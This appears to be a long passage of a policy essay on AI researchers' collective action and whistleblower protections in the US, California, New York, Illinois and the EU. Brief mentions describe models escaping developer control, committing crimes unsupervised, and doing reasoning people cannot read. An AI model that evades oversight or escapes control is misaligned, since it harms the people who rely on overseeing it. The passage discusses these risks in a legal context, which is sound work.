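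Threats of mass resignation usually fail because nobody wants to leave first. Microsoft removed most of the risk of leaving by promising every OpenAI employee a job. The staff also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal put in doubt an imminent sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Some later told Business Insider that colleagues had pressed them to sign and that few really wanted to work for Microsoft, but the board couldn't safely assume that they were bluffing.

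Investors were also pressing OpenAI's board, so the staff didn't win alone, but the company would have been worth very little without its employees. The case is the best evidence that scientists and engineers can overrule the people who formally control a company. It is weak evidence that they will do so for the sake of safety, because they used their power to remove a board whose job was to put OpenAI's mission before its profits.

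### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million that let the Pentagon use its model Claude on classified work. The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without a human operator. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits by 27 February or face penalties, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused.

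On the day of the deadline, worker groups at other companies published their first joint statement, *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, 2026), which asked their employers to refuse the same terms. Futurism's *AI Workers, and Even CEOs, Suddenly Turning Against the Trump Administration* reported that the groups represented over 700,000 workers at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That number is misleading because one of the groups, the Communications Workers of America, has about 700,000 members by itself, most of them in fields such as telephone services. The joint statement also doesn't list OpenAI among the groups' employers.

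Altman told his staff in a memo that OpenAI also opposed mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and that the dispute concerned the whole industry. But the demand to the other companies failed. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that by May, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI had all agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI for "any lawful use" on classified work. OpenAI has maintained that its contract respects the limits Altman described.

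The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Lovely says it had previously given only to companies tied to hostile governments. In November the company was still fighting the administration in court, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Anthropic's staff seem to have stiffened its position, as Curi reports that its researchers complicated attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. But Amodei had publicly refused in his own name, so they were probably holding him to a position he had already taken.

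### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning technical and political ways to slow it down if necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

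Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories at launch, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

The statement is hard to call a protest, since the head of one company and senior scientists at three others signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea when CNN asked them, while Meta declined to comment, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later helped start a rival, Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A researcher who privately worries that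 her employer is moving too fast learns from the list that hundreds of people at rival companies share the worry, and they learn the same about her. That matters because Nathan and Hyams found that people in the field tend to think of themselves as exceptions.

In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes four voluntary commitments: internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessments, and a board committee to receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord provides some of the coordination the letter's signatories wanted, but it doesn't commit anyone to slow down or to build the tools for slowing down.

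### Letters from people who have already left

Former employees can't threaten to leave, so they need help from someone else with power over the company. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI staff asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's planned restructuring, because they wanted the non-profit to keep control. Fortune quoted OpenAI's reply that the change would strengthen the non-profit. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The signatories got what they wanted on that point, probably because the attorneys general could have blocked the plan.

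Letters aimed at investors have achieved less. In November 2026 at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a "misanthropic statement" that called Anthropic reckless. One signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, urged investors to think twice before buying its shares, but Anthropic went ahead with the sale.

### The results side by side

| Campaign | Demand | Support | Company's response | Did it last? |
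|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the work and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 signatures | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build weapons | Google dropped the pledge in 2025 and accepted classified Pentagon work in 2026 |
| Google walkout, 2018 | Better handling of sexual harassment | 20,000 people | Google ended forced arbitration for full-time staff | Yes, and Congress barred forced arbitration of such claims everywhere in 2022 |
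| OpenAI, 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Over 700 of about 770 staff | Altman returned within five days, under a new board | Yes |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | End the contract | Sit-ins at two offices | Google dismissed about 50 people | Google kept the contract |
| Pentagon terms, 2026 | Employers should refuse them | Several worker groups | Google, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to "any lawful use" | Nothing to last |
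| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Government support for tools to slow AI | Over 1,200 signatures | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in principle | The accord that followed was voluntary |

The number of signatures doesn't explain much. About the same share of staff signed over Maven as at DeepMind in 2024, but only the Maven signatories got anything. How much the company would lose by conceding fits the results better. Google gave up a small contract over Maven but refused to give up a large one over Nimbus, and OpenAI's board faced losing nearly all the company's staff if it refused. The two results that lasted concerned how people were managed rather than what the company built, though six cases are too few to establish a pattern.

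### Did the protests cause the changes?

A company that changes course after a protest may have been about to do so anyway. The protest is more likely to have caused the change if it came soon afterwards and no other pressure arrived at the same time. The company's stated reason is also evidence, but managers may deny giving way to avoid encouraging more protests, or exaggerate the scientists' influence to keep them at the company. The most useful evidence is what similar companies did without a protest, since they faced the same customers, rivals and politicians.

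The protest at Google probably did cause the Maven decision. Google gave way two months after the letter, and Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Amazon and Microsoft kept working for the Pentagon, which suggests that market conditions were not driving companies away from it. But similar protests failed at Microsoft. In October 2018 some employees wrote an open letter against bidding for JEDI, and in February 2019 others objected to selling headsets to the army. Microsoft went ahead with both, and won JEDI.

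In September 2025, after months of protest by employees, several of whom it had dismissed, Microsoft cut off certain services to an Israeli military unit. It credited reporting by the Guardian, which had described how the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The protests had not achieved this before the report was published, but they may have made the report harder for Microsoft to ignore.

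The evidence that "Pacing the Frontier" caused what followed is weak on every count. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face a week earlier, and on the day the letter was launched Altman said in a podcast that the industry might have to pace itself. When OpenAI paused some training in August, it cited the break-in and its tests of Astra. Nvidia and xAI also signed the accord, though Stan's report named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as the employers of the letter's signatories. The accord therefore seems to have depended more on the White House than on the letter.

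### Did researchers change OpenAI's politics?

Curi, reporting for Axios in October 2026, credited OpenAI's researchers with the company's move towards supporting regulation and Brockman's cancellation of a $25 million political donation.

Brockman and his wife Anna had already given $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes what it considers excessive regulation of AI, and had pledged another $25 million for 2026. Some OpenAI employees were uncomfortable with the size of the couple's political gifts, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which retells a WIRED interview from February 2026. The gifts also included $25 million for a group that supports President Trump. Some researchers openly criticised Leading the Future. At the end of September, the New York Times reported that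 the couple had withdrawn their 2026 pledge to it.

Brockman's reason was that the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). That supports Curi's account, because a private gift can distract a company only if the people around it object. But customers were objecting as well as staff, and had started a campaign called QuitGPT to cancel their subscriptions. Public opinion had also turned quickly in September, after the Hugging Face break-in and a much-read resignation at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, cites polling in which 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The withdrawal came seven months after the first reports of staff discomfort and only weeks after public opinion shifted.

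The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave the same group $50 million, and nobody has reported that they backed out of anything. They faced the same voters as Brockman, so public opinion alone didn't drive every donor away. But the comparison is rough. They have no large staff of AI researchers who might resign and sell no chatbot subscriptions, so it can't separate the influence of OpenAI's staff from that of its customers.

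The withdrawal had a limited effect on the group. In late October it was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the couple gave the money personally, not on the company's behalf.

Curi gives two examples of OpenAI's new approach to regulation. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Staff say they pushed for this, while OpenAI says it bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology. Both could be true, because executives learn what the technology does from researchers. One person close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. This is useful evidence because the person had no wish to flatter the researchers, although blaming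 them may also have been easier than accepting that the executives had changed their minds. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

The timing of the California decision also fits a simpler explanation. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives now regard some regulation as inevitable and want to shape it. A company that supports a bill at the last minute, when it may well pass anyway, gains goodwill while giving up little. Researchers probably made OpenAI change its position earlier and more publicly than it otherwise would have, but outside pressure was pushing it the same way.

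### The case for a permanent organisation

Open letters end once people have signed them, and nobody checks afterwards whether the company keeps its word. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in late 2026 that AI staff should form lasting organisations instead. He pointed readers to the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which supports interested employees and is studying how to do more.

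Alexander doesn't expect employees to form official unions. In the United States, a union that wins a secret ballot can make the company bargain with it, but it also has to keep closer to workplace matters. He recommends using the looser right to concerted activity, which is action by two or more workers over working conditions. In his example, two employees with a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough. They could demand that the company hire the outside evaluators it had promised by a certain date, or publish how much computing power goes to safety. They could also contest dismissals like those of the three OpenAI researchers in October.

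Executives might also benefit from a staff organisation that threatened to protest whenever the company broke a promise. A company that promises to be careful has trouble convincing anyone, because nobody inside can enforce the promise. The threat of protest would give outsiders more reason to believe the company.

Alexander's most ambitious idea is an agreement between the staffs of rival companies. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and does more of its reasoning where people can't read it. When the researchers object, Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first. The researchers then ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike rather than build one. If they would, Altman's argument fails. Alexander accepts that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still go ahead, but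 he hopes that such deals would give governments something to build on.

A strike to slow down training would need researchers to agree, and the November debate over unreleased models showed that many don't. OpenAI's staff were nearly unanimous in 2023, when the same action served both the value of their shares and their wish to keep Altman. A strike would require people to act against their financial interest as shareholders.

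Staff in Britain have gone further towards a conventional union. In May 2026 Google DeepMind's UK employees voted to unionise, the first staff of a frontier AI company to do so. One told the Guardian that reports of Google's coming deal with the Pentagon were a particular reason for the vote. Google signed the deal anyway. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes a similar effort at Meta's London office that began after the company started recording employees' computer use to train AI. Over 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the recording.

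A British union has limited means of influencing military contracts. If an employer refuses to recognise a union voluntarily, the law can force it to bargain, but normally only over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind's staff would have to persuade Google to discuss anything else.

### What American law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". In 1962 the Supreme Court applied this to seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop, and their employer had to take them back. Alexander is therefore right that a small, informal group can have legal protection.

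He is also right that the subject matters. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that the law protects workers who campaign on issues beyond their own workplace if these affect them as employees, but not if the connection is too weak. Two other decisions show how this limit could hurt AI researchers. In 1953 the Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a pay dispute, handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. In 2004 the NLRB ruled against two nurses who had told the state that a nursing home was too hot, because they had complained on behalf of the patients. A researcher who warns that a model endangers the public is in much the same position as the nurses.

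Alexander suggests choosing issues that affect both working conditions and public safety. Staffing of safety teams and protection for people who report dangers are partly workplace matters, as is recursive self-improvement, which could put the researchers out of work. He concedes that a general danger to humanity probably doesn't count as a working condition. Staff could still strike over it, but the company could legally dismiss them, and they would have to rely on being too valuable to lose.

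The Act doesn't protect supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others, and the Supreme Court has also excluded managers who help to make company policy. These exclusions matter more in AI than in most industries, because many of the dozen top researchers whose departure would worry a company's leaders also lead teams. Some of the employees with the most bargaining power may therefore have no protection, while the junior staff who are protected are easier to replace.

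Protection is limited even for workers who qualify. A company may permanently replace those who strike for better conditions. It can't treat them as dismissed, as Alexander's summary implies, because they keep a claim to their jobs when positions open up. If a company breaks the law, the NLRB can order it to reinstate workers and compensate them for their losses, but can't fine it. Cases often take years, and by then a model will have been on sale for a long time.

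Deals between the staffs of rival companies also raise an antitrust problem. The law forbids rival companies to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei has said that they would need a narrow government waiver to coordinate a slower pace. The Center for AI Safety reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Workers are exempt when they act together in their own interest, but they can lose the exemption by combining with employers. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to shut out competitors.

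A strike pact that executives at both companies quietly welcomed would look much like that. Alexander admits that his looped transformer example may be borderline legal. He would go ahead anyway, because a court case would bring publicity and might last beyond the point when the outcome matters. A researcher should get a lawyer's opinion before relying on that reasoning, because she would be the one sued.

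### What had become law by December 2026

None of the campaigns had produced a law that limits how fast companies develop AI. The White House accord is voluntary, although its text leaves open the possibility that the commitments will become regulations. OpenAI changed its lobbying by supporting the Illinois and California bills, but Curi did not report that either had been enacted.

The clearest legal gain is protection for individuals rather than groups. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects some employees who report serious dangers. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, attributes this law and similar proposals partly to a complaint about OpenAI's secrecy agreements. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover the whole country, but Congress has not passed it.

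## What protects a scientist who reports a danger?

A scientist who reports a danger by herself has to rely on whistleblower law, because she can't count on the right to concerted activity, which covers people who act together. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger in one's organisation to someone inside or outside it who could act on the report. Whistleblower laws are meant to prevent retaliation, and they rarely stop a dangerous product. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm done to a worker because she reported or objected.

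### Dangerous but legal

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer broke a law. An accountant who tells the authorities that her company invented sales has strong protection, because fraud is a crime. A researcher who finds that a model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent may have no crime to report, since few laws forbid companies from training or selling such a model. The same is true of a biologist whose privately funded employer alters a virus to spread more easily without breaking any rule.

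Scientists who work for the federal government have wider protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one has broken a law. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts have had more than three decades to interpret that phrase. No general federal law gives company scientists the same protection.

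The gap matters because employment is at will in every American state except Montana, which means an employer can normally dismiss a worker at any time and for any reason that no law forbids. A dismissed scientist therefore has to find a law that covers her report, and then show that the report contributed to her dismissal, even though the company will usually give another reason.

### Secrets and contracts

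Much of what a scientist would want to report is a trade secret, meaning valuable information that a company takes care to keep from its competitors. Test results, training methods and unpublished sequences can all qualify. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison, and the company can also sue.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only in order to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who sends test results to a senator because a model is dangerous, though legal, can't count on that immunity.

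Most scientists also sign a confidentiality agreement, which can cover nearly everything they learn at work. A non-disparagement agreement goes further by barring the employee from criticising the company at all, even with publicly available facts. Courts may refuse to enforce such an agreement against someone who reports a crime, but the employee would have to be sued to find out. Gitau and colleagues argue that these clauses silence people even when no court would uphold them.

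### OpenAI's departure agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The agreement also forbade them to mention its existence. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which for many was worth far more than a year's salary.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI because he doubted it would act responsibly, refused to sign. He put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

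Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI similar powers and carried his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

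Sayidali and colleagues credit press coverage for the reversal, because the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act quickly. It was competing for researchers who could work elsewhere, and few would want to join a company that might take back their pay.

In July 2024 lawyers for a group of whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and other investments. They complained that OpenAI's agreements with staff made no exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up any reward for reporting. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from telling the agency about a possible violation of securities law. OpenAI replied that its policies protected staff who made legally protected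 disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure papers.

The complaint was plausible even though OpenAI wasn't publicly traded. In 2023 the SEC had fined another private company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 for departure agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards. The rule is weak because it protects staff who talk to the SEC about misleading investors, and a company may develop a dangerous model without misleading them.

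### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo signed it, and six others signed anonymously. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of the risks they feared weren't yet regulated.

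The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies to accept four principles. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay. It should give present and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. It should also let them raise concerns about its technology in public, as long as they protect trade secrets. The fourth and boldest principle was that a company should not retaliate against people who published confidential information about a risk after other channels had failed.

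Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that the letter's proposal would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, which could itself be dangerous. Colleagues might also stop sharing results with a safety team that could publish them. The signatories had partly anticipated this objection by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. But the letter left the worried employee to decide whether a process was adequate.

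The second principle has since become law in California, in a weaker form. Congress and the states have left the fourth almost untouched.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has protected some AI staff since 1 January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also has yearly revenue above $500 million.

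The strongest protection goes to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. A covered employee can report either of two things if she has reasonable cause to believe it:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from control.
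- The developer has broken the Act's own rules on transparency and safety.

The scientist can report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not punish her for such a report or use a contract to prevent it. These protections don't cover reports to journalists or the public.

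The first part protects people who report dangers that aren't illegal, but only if the dangers are very large. A chatbot that encourages a few vulnerable users to harm themselves falls well short of the threshold of 50 deaths in one incident. The first part also covers only people whose job is safety. An engineer who happens to see a worrying test result is not covered, and an outside evaluator doesn't seem to be either, because they work for someone else.

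The second part also covers a company that breaks its own published safety promises, because large developers must by law publish a safety framework and comply with it. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the authorities, and SB 53 leaves that right in place. The engineer who stumbled on the result is therefore protected if she reports a broken promise, but not if she reports a danger that the company's framework allows.

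If the company punishes a covered employee, she must show that her report was a contributing factor, which is easier than proving it was the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who files a report receives monthly updates, and directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them personally. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the channel and the duty to remind staff of their rights, but found the law's whistleblower protections inadequate overall.

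The fines are small for companies of this size. A company that breaks the framework can be fined at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. The Act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter to staff working on military contracts.

### New York and Illinois

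New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike SB 53, it has no whistleblower section, but since 2022 the state's general labour law has protected employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. The protection is not limited to safety staff or to dangers expected to cause 50 deaths. Workers normally have to try to tell their employer before going to a public body, unless, for example, the danger is imminent.

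Illinois gave most private employees a similar right in 2025. Its new frontier AI law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law gives covered employees whistleblower protections and internal reporting processes, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It gives individuals no new right to sue under the Act itself, but it amends the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against people who report violations in good faith, and workers can sue under that law.

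A scientist in New York may therefore have broader protection than one in San Francisco, where the best-known AI whistleblower law applies.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or an "AI violation", which includes breaches of federal law and "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Present and former employees and contractors could report to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or someone in the company with power to act.

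A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could take the case to a jury if the Secretary hadn't reached a final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice the pay she had lost, and compensation including legal costs. No contract, including an agreement like OpenAI's, could waive these rights.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but list several weaknesses. They worry most about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which federal whistleblower law has never used. A scientist might have to prove both that the danger was real and that her company's response was inadequate. A company that had made even a superficial response could argue that it was appropriate and that her report therefore had no protection.

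Their second objection is that the bill protects people who work for the company but not those who work for third-party evaluators, who may notice that the company has published only its flattering results. A similar problem arose after Congress passed a law in 2002 to protect staff who reported fraud at publicly traded companies. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to cover subsidiaries.

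The bill also leaves unclear how much lost pay a whistleblower would recover. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. The bill doubles lost "back pay", but courts haven't settled whether that includes shares that would have vested later. The bill also doesn't protect people on work visas whose employer withdraws its sponsorship, so they could have to leave the country even if they eventually win their case.

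Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, although twenty-two groups had urged the responsible Senate committee to act. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

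Another proposal, a House draft of June 2026, could help or harm staff because it combined protection for whistleblowers with a three-year ban on state laws governing AI development, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become a federal matter, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Whether California's protections for staff would survive might then depend on the final wording. By December Trahan was reworking the bill that contains the safety rules so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

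### Europe

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers many subjects, and each member state has written it into national law. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers, so it protects outside evaluators too.

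To be protected under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a worker needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She can report to her employer or directly to the authorities, including the EU's AI Office, which opened a channel for confidential reports in November 2025. The directive counts an act as a breach if it is unlawful or if it defeats the purpose of the rules. Workers may therefore be able to report a company that follows the letter of the AI Act but undermines its purpose.

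She can also go public and keep her protection if the authorities haven't acted within three months (six in some cases), if the public is in imminent danger, or if going to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. This rule resembles the fourth principle in "A Right to Warn". No American law gives AI staff an equivalent, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add one.

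In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, a 1998 law protects workers who reasonably believe that their report is in the public interest and shows that someone's health or safety is in danger. The protection applies even if no one has broken a law. A contract can't remove it, though the conditions for going to the press are strict.

### One launch in three places

Suppose a scientist tests a new model for a large AI company. She finds that it has passed the danger level at which the company's published framework requires stronger safeguards before launch. The safeguards aren't ready. She tells the head of product, who launches the model anyway, and she wonders whether to report the problem to anyone else.

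In California the scientist is a covered employee, because assessing this kind of risk is her job. The launch probably violated the company's framework and therefore the law, so she can report it to the attorney general without proving that anyone will be hurt. If the company fires her, it will need strong evidence of another reason.

Her position is weaker if the executives rewrote the framework just before the launch. The company has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, and a launch that follows the new version doesn't break the company's promises. Her protection would then depend on the danger itself. A model that has crossed a threshold for helping to make biological weapons might meet the Act's test of more than 50 casualties, but one that has crossed a milder threshold probably wouldn't.

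A colleague on the product team who saw the same results could report the broken framework under the general statute. If the company fired him within 90 days, he might benefit from a California law that Gitau and colleagues recommend as a model for Congress. The law presumes that punishment so soon after certain protected actions is retaliation, unless the employer can show otherwise.

If she works in Texas, the company can probably dismiss her legally. Texas has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Its courts protect an employee fired solely for refusing to commit an illegal act, but she wasn't asked to commit one. California's law probably doesn't help, because courts generally presume that a state's employment rules don't apply outside that state.

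Two federal laws might cover her, but both depend on facts that have little to do with how dangerous the model is. If the company is publicly traded and has told investors that it follows its framework, she could report that it misled them. If the model is part of a federal contract, she may have the protection that contractors' employees get when they report a serious danger to the public.

In France or Germany, a scientist can report to a national authority or to the EU's AI Office. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company's own safety threshold isn't law, but ignoring it is good evidence that the company has breached this duty. If her employer treats her worse after she reports, it has to prove that it acted for other reasons.

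| | California | Texas | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law protect her report? | Yes, if the launch broke the published framework or created a catastrophic risk | Usually not | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the launch breached the AI Act or defeated its purpose |
| Whom can she tell? | The attorney general, a federal authority, or managers who can act | No one, unless a federal law applies | Her employer, a national authority or the AI Office, and sometimes the public |
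| What if she loses her job? | A court can intervene while the case continues, and the company must justify the dismissal | She normally has no claim | The employer must justify the dismissal, and compensation varies by country |

None of these laws takes the model off the market. California's attorney general could seek a fine, and the AI Office has stronger powers, including restricting a model. Either would need time to investigate, and the model would already be in use.

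### Biotechnology

Biotechnology has no equivalent of SB 53, so a company biologist who reports a danger must rely on older laws. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 protects workers who complain about hazards at work. The Act covers a technician who reports that a broken safety cabinet is exposing staff to an engineered virus. A colleague who warns that the virus could cause an epidemic if it left the building has a weaker claim, because the Act concerns the safety of employees. A worker who is punished for complaining must file with the Department of Labor within 30 days of the retaliation, and only the department can take the case to court.

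A 2011 federal law protects food company employees who report breaches of food safety rules, including those at companies that make genetically engineered ingredients. Drug company employees have no general equivalent. They often use the False Claims Act instead, a law against defrauding the government that dates from the American Civil War.

Under the False Claims Act, a scientist who knows that her company has defrauded the government can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. Suppose a company hides evidence that its drug damages the heart, and government health programmes pay $50 million for prescriptions they would otherwise have refused. The company may owe three times the loss, or $150 million, plus penalties. If the government takes over the case, the scientist receives 15% to 25% of what it recovers, up to $37.5 million here. If it declines and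 she wins without it, she receives 25% to 30%. Most cases settle for less than the maximum. The Act also forbids retaliation, and a worker who suffers it can get her job back with double back pay.

Rewards on this scale help pay for lawyers and make up for a ruined career. But they depend on the government having lost money, so a scientist who reports a frightening experiment on which it has spent nothing gets no reward. She must also file the case in secret, and it often stays secret for years while officials investigate, so she can't use it to warn patients. The future of these suits is also uncertain, because a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that private people can't constitutionally bring them, though other courts had upheld them for decades.

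Scientists can have wider protection if their employer receives federal money. Gitau and colleagues cite a law that protects employees of federal contractors and grant recipients who report, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A biologist at a company with a federal grant may therefore be protected if she reports a dangerous virus experiment, when a biologist at a privately funded company would not be. The government's recent rules on risky virus research and DNA screening strengthen her position, because breaking them can also violate the terms of the grant.

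False Claims Act cases against AI companies are also possible. Legal 500 gives the example of AI washing, in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. The same logic would apply to a developer that sold the government a model after lying about its safety tests.

### Reporting inside the company

Most concerns start with a manager or an internal channel, and companies make different promises in their policies. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its departure agreements. Under the policy, staff can go to a manager, the legal or human resources teams, or an anonymous hotline, and OpenAI confirms their right to contact government agencies.

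Anthropic's approach was more specific to safety. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy issued that same month, it promised staff a way to report anonymously that the company wasn't following the policy. It also promised that non-disparagement terms would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public or revealing that the terms existed. Anthropic had reason to be explicit, because it had admitted a few months earlier that some of its departure agreements contained such terms.

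Google relies largely on its parent company's general code of conduct, which forbids retaliation and gives staff a helpline for reporting any kind of misconduct. A Google DeepMind researcher can use the helpline to report a dangerous model, but the code wasn't written with dangerous models in mind. SB 53 has narrowed these differences for covered employees in California by requiring all the large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and regular updates to those who use it.

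A warning sent through a reporting channel can be received and still ignored. According to a New York Times report described in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI staff warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, but executives dismissed the warnings to keep releases on schedule. Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If only four people ran a test, the executive who reads a complaint about it can guess who wrote it.

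### Where to get help

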